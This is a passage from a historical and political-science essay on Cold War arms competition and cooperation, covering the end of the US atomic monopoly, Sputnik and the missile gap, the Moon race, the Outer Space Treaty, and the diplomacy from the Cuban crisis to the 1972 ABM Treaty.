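The Soviet test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. One war plan had assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and some officials had been confident enough to oppose a programme for detecting foreign tests. The test showed that the Soviet Union had acquired a familiar weapon years earlier than leaders in Washington had expected, although Bush and Conant had predicted roughly this timing in 1944.

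Of the four explanations, the one based on power and threat best accounts for the outcome. The Soviet Union built a bomb as fast as it could, the United States would not disarm first, and each took the other's caution as evidence of bad intentions. Capabilities alone would not have produced the same result, since Truman became less interested in a deal as he came to see Soviet policy as aggressive, when the Soviet Union still had no bomb.

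The theory explains less well why Washington made the offer. A realist could say that the United States was trying to bargain with its monopoly while it still had value, but the officials most concerned with relative power, such as Groves, expected the monopoly to last and saw no need to give it up. The offer came from an epistemic community of scientists and science administrators, whose 1944 arguments reappear in the 1946 report. They had influence while politicians needed someone to explain the bomb, but lost much of it when Truman gave the plan to Baruch. By mid-1947, Oppenheimer himself wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

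Oppenheimer and his colleagues saw international ownership as a new way of thinking about security, which was close to complex learning, while Truman and Baruch treated it as a new method of protecting an American advantage and dropped it when it stopped looking useful. Legro's theory helps explain why the scientists' view did not spread further. The policy of relying on an American monopoly had not yet failed in 1946, and by the time it did, with the Soviet test of August 1949, few influential people still supported international control. Edward Teller and other physicists already had another proposal, to build a far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the United States tested one in November 1952.

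## Sputnik, the missile gap and the first rules for space, 1957–1975

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. It weighed 84 kilograms and carried a radio transmitter and a battery that lasted three weeks, but no scientific instruments. It could not photograph or attack anything. Yet within a year the United States had sped up its missile programmes, founded two agencies and started paying for science teaching in schools. In 1961 it committed itself to landing a person on the Moon.

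### What Eisenhower already knew

President Dwight Eisenhower had plenty of warning that the first satellite would impress people. Analysts at RAND predicted in 1946 that a satellite "would inflame the imagination of mankind", and in 1955 the CIA expected that the first country to launch one would gain enormous prestige. Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, shows that Eisenhower understood this but cared more about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads between continents, and about a secret programme for satellites that would photograph the Soviet Union.

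The spy satellites raised a legal problem, because no agreed rule allowed a satellite to pass over a foreign country without permission. Eisenhower wanted a harmless scientific satellite to establish a right to fly over other countries first. Partly for that reason, he chose a rocket based on the Navy's atmospheric research over an Army missile that could have reached orbit as early as 1956. Sputnik established the right instead. It flew over the United States and many other countries, and no government objected, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy.

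Sputnik added little to what Eisenhower knew about Soviet weapons, because the Soviet government had already announced a successful ICBM test in late August. American bombers could still destroy the Soviet Union, and on 9 October he told reporters that the satellite posed "no additional threat to the United States", as NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* recounts. He had political reasons to play down the satellite, but Barnhart concludes that he meant what he said. Eisenhower thought a race for achievements in space would be "unnecessary, wasteful".

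The August missile test made little impression on the world's press, while Sputnik, launched on the same type of rocket, made a huge one. People could pick up the satellite's signal on their radios and look for it through binoculars, but the missile test gave them nothing to see or hear. If governments responded only to changes in military power, the test should have alarmed them more than the satellite.

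### Alarm in Washington, calm elsewhere

A year after Sputnik, the social psychologist Donald Michael used polls to argue at a seminar that most Americans had reacted more like the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, which ran a short article on page three, than the *New York Times*, which announced the satellite in an unusual three-row headline. His evidence is preserved in *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), from the International Affairs Seminars of Washington.

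Six months before Sputnik's launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. After it, only about half told Gallup they were surprised that the Russians had launched one first. In an Opinion Research Corporation survey, 13 per cent thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65 per cent believed their country could launch a satellite within thirty days, but it took nearly four months.

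People in Washington and Chicago were also divided when Gallup asked whether Sputnik had been a serious blow to American prestige. Michael reported that half said yes, while *The Province of All Mankind* gives 43 per cent, with 46 per cent saying no. Michael thought any trauma was among leaders in Washington, who took the amount of news coverage as a measure of public feeling.

Some politicians also had reasons to encourage alarm. Senator Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, held well-publicised hearings on the country's defences. His aide George Reedy said the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water" if the Democrats handled it properly.

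Public fear grew over the following months. Gallup soon found that half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles. *American Heritage* reports that by early 1958 more than a third thought Soviet rockets could destroy most American cities within hours. Politicians and journalists had encouraged this fear, but there had also been more bad news. In November the Soviet Union launched a second, much heavier satellite with a dog aboard, and in December an American rocket exploded two seconds after lift-off. The polls cannot show how much of the fear came from persuasion and how much from these events. The two were also connected. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* attributes the Soviet decision to press ahead with the second satellite partly to the outcry in the American press.

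### The Gaither report, new agencies and the education act

In the spring of 1957, before Sputnik, Eisenhower asked a committee of outside experts to study fallout shelters. The committee, led at first by H. Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation, widened its study to all of nuclear defence and reported on 7 November. It warned that by about 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended roughly $44 billion in extra spending over several years, about as much as the country then spent on defence in a year.

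Eisenhower rejected most of this, but newspapers obtained the main findings in December, which made his calm look like complacency. The report is weak evidence that Sputnik changed its authors' minds. They had done most of the work before the launch, and some, including the former State Department official Paul Nitze, had argued for much larger forces since 1950.

Eisenhower asked Congress for $1.3 billion to speed up missile programmes. He admitted that two-thirds of it was "more to stabilize public opinion" than to meet a military need. Although his own assessment of the Soviet threat had hardly changed, he was spending money to reassure a public that had become more alarmed.

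In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), partly to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from running rival space projects. Eisenhower at first wanted to keep the entire space programme inside the department, where officials would be less tempted to spend money on spectacle. He changed his mind after advisers argued that a civilian agency would be better for science and for the country's reputation. People who wanted to keep the arms race out of space also favoured civilian control. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened that October.

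The cabinet discussed science and mathematics teaching on 2 December 1957, according to the documents listed in the Eisenhower Library's *Sputnik and Space Race*. The National Defense Education Act followed in September 1958 and provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

Supporters of federal aid to education had been trying for years to pass such a law. Many conservatives thought schools were the states' responsibility, and many southern politicians feared that federal money would bring pressure to desegregate. Presenting the bill as a defence measure helped overcome this resistance. The act therefore passes the timing test for a group using a shock as an opportunity. It is also a mild case of securitization, since Congress had long resisted this federal role and accepted it in the name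 of national defence.

### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs sooner and in larger numbers than the United States. This supposed "missile gap" is a standard example of threat inflation, or presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports.

Soviet leaders encouraged belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the episode, reprints a formerly classified history by two of the agency's analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter. The history compares the forecasts in the main intelligence estimate of 1959, formally approved in February 1960, with the numbers of Soviet ICBM launchers that analysts established later.

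| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The majority forecast was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 and four or five times too high for mid-1963. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1963 was seven times too high.

The analysts had started from what Soviet factories could produce. Their low figures assumed that one plant was making missiles and their high figures assumed two. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a poor weapon because it weighed more than 200 tonnes, needed enormous launch facilities and used fuel that crews could not leave in the missile for long. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better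 model. But Soviet leaders kept testing the SS-6, and the analysts took the tests as a sign that many would be deployed.

Some evidence at the time cast doubt on the missile gap. By April 1960 an intelligence working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a large missile programme could need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found signs of such an effort. Air Force officers replied that American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. They were right, but the same argument could have been used to justify almost any estimate of the number of missiles.

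Officials who lowered the estimates also seemed to be playing politics. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. A year earlier, his predecessor had said that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the method to get a more convenient answer.

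### Who gained, and what the photographs showed

In August 1960 the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Bird and Bird point out that the highest forecasts came from the service most likely to benefit from them. The Air Force operated America's long-range bombers and ICBMs, so forecasts of a larger Soviet force helped justify a larger Air Force budget. The Army and Navy forecasts were much more accurate, but those services were competing with the Air Force for money, so their accuracy does not prove that they were impartial.

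The supposed missile gap gave Democrats an issue for the 1960 election, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it. Khrushchev also benefited, since bluffing about missiles let him look strong in his dispute with the West over Berlin without paying to build them. In the longer run, the bluff hurt the Soviet Union. American leaders responded to the Soviet ICBM and satellite launches by starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and by 1961 at the latest the United States was ahead in ICBMs.

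Satellite photographs settled the question of whether the Soviet Union had a large missile force. American U-2 spy planes stopped flying over the country after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. That August the secret Corona satellite programme recovered its first film from orbit. The images were less detailed than the U-2's, but this one mission produced more usable coverage than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Analysts could now rule sites out, which they had to do to prove that a large missile force did not exist. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, also told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

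In June 1961, US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. The *National Intelligence Estimate* of 21 September, since published by the State Department, reduced this to between 10 and 25. Even the low end was too high, as a later count put the number in the middle of that year at four. Analysts had good coverage of only a little more than half the likely deployment areas, and they allowed for missiles they might have missed.

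The Air Force dissented again, keeping to a much higher figure of about 50 for the Soviet force. This dissent is better evidence of threat inflation than the original error, because the majority made that error, though large, with little information and corrected it when the photographs arrived.

The same September estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Western Europe. Analysts had judged the size of the missile threat to America's allies about right, but they had exaggerated the threat to the United States itself, which mattered most in American politics. The imbalance in long-range missiles actually favoured the United States, and it was part of the background to the Cuban crisis of 1962.

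### Prestige and the Moon

Fear of Soviet missiles can explain why the United States built more missiles, but not why it sent people to the Moon. Barnhart argues that American leaders wanted prestige, and that governments competing for prestige behave differently from those competing for security.

By Barnhart's definition, a state has prestige if everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admired quality. A secret weapon can make a country safer but cannot bring it prestige, because people don't know that others know about it. A prestige project does not need a military use, but it has to be difficult for others to match, dramatic enough to attract attention and simple enough for non-experts to understand.

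Barnhart expects a race for prestige to begin when a state ranked just below the leader succeeds in the field for which the leader is most admired. Sputnik fits this description. American standing since 1945 had rested largely on technology, and many analysts then believed the Soviet economy was catching up. Two weeks after the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported that American prestige had taken a severe blow. In a 1960 survey, 59 per cent of French respondents expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science within ten years, and 18 per cent expected the United States to.

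Eisenhower tried to shift the contest to the economy, farming or useful space science. By 1960 American satellites were more numerous and more sophisticated than Soviet ones, but this impressed few people abroad. He partly gave in and approved Saturn, a huge rocket with no use as a missile, because he thought only a big booster would have a major psychological effect. He still would not pay for a flight to the Moon.

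Kennedy took office in January 1961. In April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy asked Johnson, by then his vice-president, to find a dramatic space project "in which we could win". A Moon landing needed a far larger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead would count for less. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to fund a landing.

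Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had advised him that major achievements in space brought prestige even when their military, scientific or commercial value was marginal. This is strong evidence for Barnhart's interpretation, because a defence secretary would normally have reason to stress military value. Kennedy told NASA's leaders in 1962, "I am not that interested in space." When they argued for a wider scientific programme, he brought up a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford that supposedly made America first in the world, though he could not remember what it was. He also said he would have chosen a project on Earth, such as desalinating seawater, if it had been equally dramatic.

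The Moon programme took more than 4 per cent of the federal budget at its peak. It was less popular than people now remember, according to *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions of US Human Spaceflight*, so Kennedy was not just following public opinion. It is also uncertain whether the programme achieved what he hoped. Barnhart cites the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, who thinks prestige is an illusion that gives states little influence. If Mercer is right, American leaders overestimated what prestige could do for their country. They still wanted it, some for the influence they thought it brought and others because they worried about national confidence, which resembles the collective self-esteem that Wendt counts among a state's basic needs.

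It is hard to say whether Sputnik changed what the United States wanted or only how it pursued it. In January 1958 the first American satellite, Explorer 1, went up on an Army rocket, an option Eisenhower had earlier refused. That looks like a new aim, but Sputnik had also removed one of his objections by settling the right of satellites to fly over other countries. The Moon landing is a clearer case of a changed aim. Eisenhower refused to pay for it, and Kennedy agreed to months later, although the cost and technical risk were much the same. The country gave prestige a higher priority mainly because it had a new president, and he acted after Gagarin's flight, more than three years after Sputnik. Politicians who later called for a "Sputnik moment" in AI tended to leave out this delay.

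### An offer to go together

On 20 September 1963 Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union consider "a joint expedition to the moon". He had raised the idea privately with Khrushchev in 1961 without success. Relations had improved after the Cuban crisis and the test ban treaty, and members of Congress were complaining about the cost of the Moon programme.

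The proposal for a joint landing was hard to reconcile with Kennedy's reason for going to the Moon. Less than a year earlier, he had told NASA that everything it did should serve the aim of getting there before the Russians. By landing together, both countries would have given up the chance to be first. Soviet engineers would also have had to show Americans their rockets, which were closely related to their missiles.

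The Soviet government did not take up the offer. Kennedy told NASA in November to prepare proposals for cooperation, ten days before his assassination. In December Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with another country without congressional consent. The offer may have been sincere, but a joint landing would have required both countries to share the prestige that had justified the expense.

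### The Outer Space Treaty

Rules for space were easier to agree on. The UN General Assembly had passed resolutions in 1961 and 1963 against territorial claims and nuclear weapons in space. In early 1966 a Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the Moon, and American officials worried that people would land there before any binding law was in place. They also wanted to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the war in Vietnam. President Johnson proposed a treaty in May, and both governments submitted drafts in June. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, recalled that the two sides agreed on about 80 per cent of the content at the start.

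The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 27 January 1967. The US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none, and 116 countries had ratified it by 2025, according to the Orange County Bar Association's *Space Law 101* (2025). Articles II and IV, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, contain the main prohibitions. The treaty's omissions are just as important. The largest, noted in the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, concerns ballistic missiles.

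| The treaty bans | The treaty leaves alone |
|---|---|
| National claims to space, the Moon or other celestial bodies | Spy satellites |
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or otherwise stationed in space | Ballistic missiles that pass through space on the way to a target |
| Military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Conventional weapons in orbit, and weapons that attack satellites from the ground |

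The two serious disputes were over inspection and satellite-tracking stations. American negotiators wanted access "at all times" to other countries' installations on the Moon, while the Soviets would allow visits only on a reciprocal basis. The Soviets also demanded that any country hosting one power's tracking stations offer the same facilities to the others. In the autumn of 1966 the Americans accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice, and the Soviets dropped their demand over tracking stations.

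The Baruch Plan would have opened existing Soviet facilities to inspection, but in 1966 the negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty were arguing about access to Moon bases that nobody had built. The treaty gave no right to examine satellites before launch, so its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to open sites on its own territory.

Historians disagree about how much the treaty achieved. Walter McDougall called it "all show and no substance" as a way of making space a sanctuary, and other sceptics argue that the superpowers gave up weapons they had little use for. A missile on the ground could deliver a warhead more cheaply and efficiently than a bomb in orbit. Two days before the signing, the Soviet military tested a weapon designed to send a warhead partway round the Earth. American officials later accepted that such a weapon did not break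 the treaty as long as it came down before completing an orbit and carried no warhead in tests.

Hal Brands gives the treaty more credit, arguing that it helped create the conditions for more ambitious arms agreements later. It also blocked the plans of several Air Force generals who had hoped to control space with orbital weapons. Nobody could be certain in 1966 that such weapons would stay impractical, and it may have been easier to rule them out early than to give them up later.

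The negotiations mostly support the sceptics, since neither government had to abandon a programme it valued. The first American draft covered only celestial bodies, and the Americans quickly agreed to extend it to all of space because doing so did not interfere with their plans. Soviet policy did change on one important matter, spy satellites. Soviet diplomats wanted to outlaw them until 1963, but dropped the demand that year, by which time the Soviet Union was flying its own. The United States had wanted freedom to fly over other countries since before Sputnik, and the Soviet Union came to want the same freedom once it had spy satellites.

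### Apollo–Soyuz

American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, which ended the race. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to a joint flight in Earth orbit. On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the two crews visited each other over about two days.

The engineers had to make the two spacecraft compatible. Apollo's cabin held pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, and Soyuz held ordinary air at normal pressure, so a cosmonaut moving straight from Soyuz to Apollo risked decompression sickness. The Americans built an airlock between the spacecraft, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz. Earlier docking systems had needed an active half and a passive half. The two teams designed one in which either craft could take the active role, which also spared both countries the embarrassment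 of being the passive partner.

Both governments had reasons to want the Apollo–Soyuz flight even if their views of security had not changed. It let the Soviet Union appear as an equal after losing the race to the Moon, and it let NASA use a leftover Apollo spacecraft when it had no other crewed flights planned for several years. The mission did not limit any weapons. Some American critics feared that it would give away technology, but the risk was much smaller than in the joint Moon programme Kennedy had proposed, and the United States had already made the first landing, so it would not have to share it.

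The 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission does not seem to have changed what either government wanted in space, because cooperation of this kind did not survive the return of Cold War tension in the late 1970s. The two countries discussed a second joint mission, but it never flew. An American spacecraft did not dock with a Russian one again until 1995, four years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

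## From the Cuban Missile Crisis to the treaty limiting missile defence, 1962–1972

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to nuclear war than ever before. Ten years later they signed a treaty in which each promised to leave nearly all its cities undefended against the other's missiles. They were still rivals, and each had far more long-range missiles than in 1962.

### What Kennedy and Khrushchev took from the Cuban crisis

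Khrushchev wanted a cheap way to narrow the American lead in long-range missiles, and he wanted to protect Cuba's communist government from an American invasion. In the summer of 1962 he secretly began sending medium-range missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach American cities. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

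The missiles in Cuba were an existing type of weapon in a new location. The crisis showed both leaders how easily they could lose control of events. On 27 October a Soviet officer in Cuba ordered an American spy plane shot down without permission from Moscow, and another American pilot strayed over Siberia. Kennedy's advisers were discussing an invasion without knowing that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons. One long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. Khrushchev later broadcast his acceptance of Kennedy's terms on Radio Moscow to save time.

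Kennedy afterwards put the odds of war at between one in three and even. In June 1963 he said that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that left an opponent to choose between a humiliating retreat and a nuclear war. Khrushchev had made a similar point in a letter to him during the crisis, comparing the two leaders to men pulling at opposite ends of a knotted rope, who might tighten the knot until neither could untie it. He was bargaining, but the letter was private and he wrote it before either government changed its policy, so it is fairly good evidence of what he believed.

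Other Soviet officials drew a different lesson. The diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. The Soviet force of intercontinental missiles grew from 38 launchers in mid-1962 to about 1,500 in 1972. Soviet leaders had approved some of these missiles before the crisis, so the crisis does not explain the whole build-up. A government could want both to avoid another such crisis and to be stronger if one came.

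### The hotline and the test ban

PNND, a network of legislators who favour nuclear disarmament, dates the idea of a direct link between Washington and Moscow to 1954. The two governments acted on it only after the Cuban crisis, when they signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The link used a transatlantic cable and a radio circuit, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. It carried typed messages rather than speech, so each government could write in its own language and the other could translate carefully.

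American negotiators wanted to keep the hotline for emergencies, such as a military crisis developing too quickly for normal consultation (quoted in FAS's *Hotline*). Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "limited but practical". It was a confidence-building measure, a modest arrangement that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting arms. Neither side had to open its laboratories to inspection or give up weapons, so the objections that had defeated the Baruch Plan did not arise.

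The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, not to join the fighting.

On 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, agreeing to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Because they could not agree on inspections, they could still test underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders. Governments could detect explosions in the air or sea from a distance, but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. American negotiators wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev offered two or three.

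Both governments faced public alarm about radioactive fallout, which had turned up in children's milk. Both also expected the ban to hinder countries that did not yet have a bomb, especially China. China refused to sign, as did France. The treaty did more for public health than for disarmament, because the superpowers gave up little. They had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, and American military leaders accepted the treaty on condition that underground testing continued vigorously. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

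### The non-proliferation treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy said that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Under it, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but not pass them on. All other members promised not to acquire any and to accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear plants. In return they kept the right to nuclear power, and the nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

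Soviet leaders wanted above all to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. American leaders feared that each new nuclear state would make crises harder to manage. To get a non-proliferation treaty, the United States dropped a plan for a NATO fleet in which West Germany and other members would have shared control of nuclear missiles. At the Glassboro summit in June 1967, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the two foreign ministers discussed non-proliferation while their leaders met separately. Two months later their governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty.

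The scholar Hedley Bull observed at the time that agreements like this one served the superpowers' joint interest in keeping the existing distribution of power. India objected on similar grounds and refused to sign. Hatz reports the argument that mutual vulnerability made the treaty possible. The dates fit that argument, but the Chinese bomb and the settlement of the NATO question would explain the timing just as well.

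Later scholars came to see the nuclear order as having two parts, limits on the number of nuclear states and stability between the two main rivals. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era* calls these "twin pillars", a phrase borrowed from the historian Lawrence Freedman. The argument about stability came to centre on missile defence.

### Why a defence can lead to more warheads

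Mutual vulnerability lasted only as long as each superpower kept enough weapons safe in silos and submarines to destroy the other after being attacked. The argument against missile defence starts from this vulnerability, even though such a defence seems harmless because an interceptor can only destroy a missile that someone has already fired.

Suppose Soviet leaders think that 200 warheads landing on American cities would be enough to deter an attack, and that they have 200 that would survive an American first strike. With no American defence, they can stop building. If the United States then builds a defence that stops half of them, only 100 would arrive, so the Soviet Union needs 400 surviving warheads to be as safe as before. If the defence stops a share *p* of the warheads, the Soviet Union needs 200/(1 − *p*) surviving warheads.

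| Share of warheads the defence stops | Surviving warheads the rival needs for 200 to arrive |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| A quarter | 267 |
| Half | 400 |
| Three-quarters | 800 |

Soviet planners could not test an American defence, so they would probably assume it worked well. If they prepared for one that stopped half their warheads, but it stopped only a fifth, 320 of the 400 would arrive. The United States would have paid for a defence that exposed it to 60 per cent more warheads than before.

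Whether a rival responds in this way depends partly on cost, as in Jervis's example of Britain and Russia. American analysts thought the Soviet Union could offset each dollar the United States spent on missile defence for much less than a dollar. Offsetting defences became cheaper still when engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target.

A missile defence could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads and the United States has interceptors that can stop 150. If the Soviet Union launches all its warheads, 850 get through. If the United States strikes first and destroys 800, only 50 of the remaining 200 can get through. The defence is therefore most useful to a country that attacks first, and in a crisis both governments would know this.

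The figures are invented, and the argument applies to the defence of cities. Interceptors around missile silos can have the opposite effect, because they protect a country's ability to retaliate. A small defence might also stop an accidental launch or an attack by a country with few missiles. Many American officers found the argument odd because, as the historian Marc Trachtenberg explained, it seemed to imply that the United States should not aim at Soviet missiles and perhaps should not defend its own cities even if it could.

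### Persuading Soviet officials

Jerome Wiesner, who helped spread this argument, had been staff director of the Gaither study in 1957. The work convinced him that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts. He later became Kennedy's science adviser. In 1964 he and the physicist Herbert York made their case in a magazine article. Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report, called the article "outrageous, an incitement".

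Scientists also took the argument abroad. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. At a Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how missile defence could drive an arms race. From 1965 the chemist Paul Doty ran a smaller Soviet-American group that met for ten years.

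At first most of their Soviet counterparts disagreed. In November 1964 the Soviet army paraded what appeared to be an interceptor missile, and the government was building a defensive system around Moscow. General Nikolai Talensky wrote in 1965 that there was "no more dangerous illusion" than the idea that nuclear war could still serve political ends. Yet he supported missile defence, because he did not want his country's safety to depend on an enemy's restraint. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin replied that denying the possibility of victory would lead to "moral disarmament".

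American leaders were also divided. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) shows that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff still disagreed about missile defence after settling most of the military budget. A month later Johnson called in the chiefs and a group of scientists. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists all four men who had served as the president's science adviser since Sputnik as attending. York, who was also there, later recalled that all the scientists advised against trying to defend the population from a Soviet attack.

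John Maurer (2018) adds a more political motive in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Johnson was paying for both the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and he wanted to avoid a costly race in interceptors. He also feared that conservatives would punish him if only the United States limited its interceptors, so he needed the Soviet Union to do the same.

Johnson met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. Over lunch on the first day, McNamara explained to Kosygin why limiting missile defence would help both countries. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records Kosygin's objection that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. Kosygin said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones,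 and he complained of a "commercial approach" to the problem.

McNamara answered that he wanted to limit both offence and defence. Johnson asked repeatedly when and where talks could start. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he also suggested that military spending could fall if Moscow sent less equipment to North Vietnam while the United States found a way to reduce the fighting in the South. Kosygin wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first. A study of early summits in the Reagan Library's collection describes the Glassboro discussions as "Talking Past One Another".

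Kosygin's point was reasonable, because a country with fewer or less accurate missiles would gain little from giving up its defences while its rival kept adding warheads. McNamara's own government did not follow his argument consistently. In a speech in September 1967, he explained why a large defence against the Soviet Union would be futile and announced a smaller one against China. In June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said his government was ready for talks. Johnson called off the start of the talks after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August, and they began under President Richard Nixon in November 1969.

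### How Washington arrived at the 1972 treaty

Nixon had promised voters he would restore American superiority. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually produce a far better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed a system of twelve sites called Safeguard. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, the head of the government's arms control agency, wanted to ban such systems as soon as possible.

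In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first part of Safeguard, and the vice-president broke the tie. Maurer reports that Laird and Packard then gave up hope of getting all twelve sites soon, and began to favour a strict treaty that would limit Soviet defences to the level Congress would fund for the United States. In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each country to one or two sites, and Soviet negotiators accepted the idea in principle.

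Laird and Packard regretted the offer almost at once, because the Senate now seemed willing to pay for more sites. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American bases for each Soviet one. It later suggested that the United States deploy thousands of small interceptors at its missile silos, while the Soviet Union would keep only its site at Moscow. Nixon decided that Soviet leaders would never accept unequal numbers. He and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

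| What each side could do | What neither side could do |
|---|---|
| Place up to 100 interceptors at each of two sites, cut to one site in 1974 | Defend its whole territory |
| Test approved systems at agreed ranges | Test or deploy interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers |
| Research new kinds of defence, short of testing them | Give such systems to other countries |
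| Withdraw on six months' notice if its "supreme interests" were at risk | Interfere with the satellites the other side used to check compliance |

The Soviet Union, which had once wanted to outlaw spy satellites, now relied on them to check compliance with a treaty. The satellites also let both governments do without inspections on the ground, which Soviet leaders had resisted since 1946.

On the same day, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a five-year agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* argues that this agreement spurred the arms race and led to a sizeable build-up. The United States had developed missiles with several warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. The ABM Treaty largely removed that reason, but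 the United States kept deploying them and the Soviet Union soon followed. This counts strongly against the view that each side was simply reacting to the other's defences. Once the US military had the new missiles, it found other uses for them, such as attacking more Soviet targets.

### Whose ideas, and how much learning?

Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives American experts much of the credit for the ABM Treaty. He argues that an epistemic community of strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control, that the American government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and that the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. The experts belonged to several factions that agreed on enough to oppose the same rivals, including supporters of disarmament and people who thought the United States could win a nuclear war.

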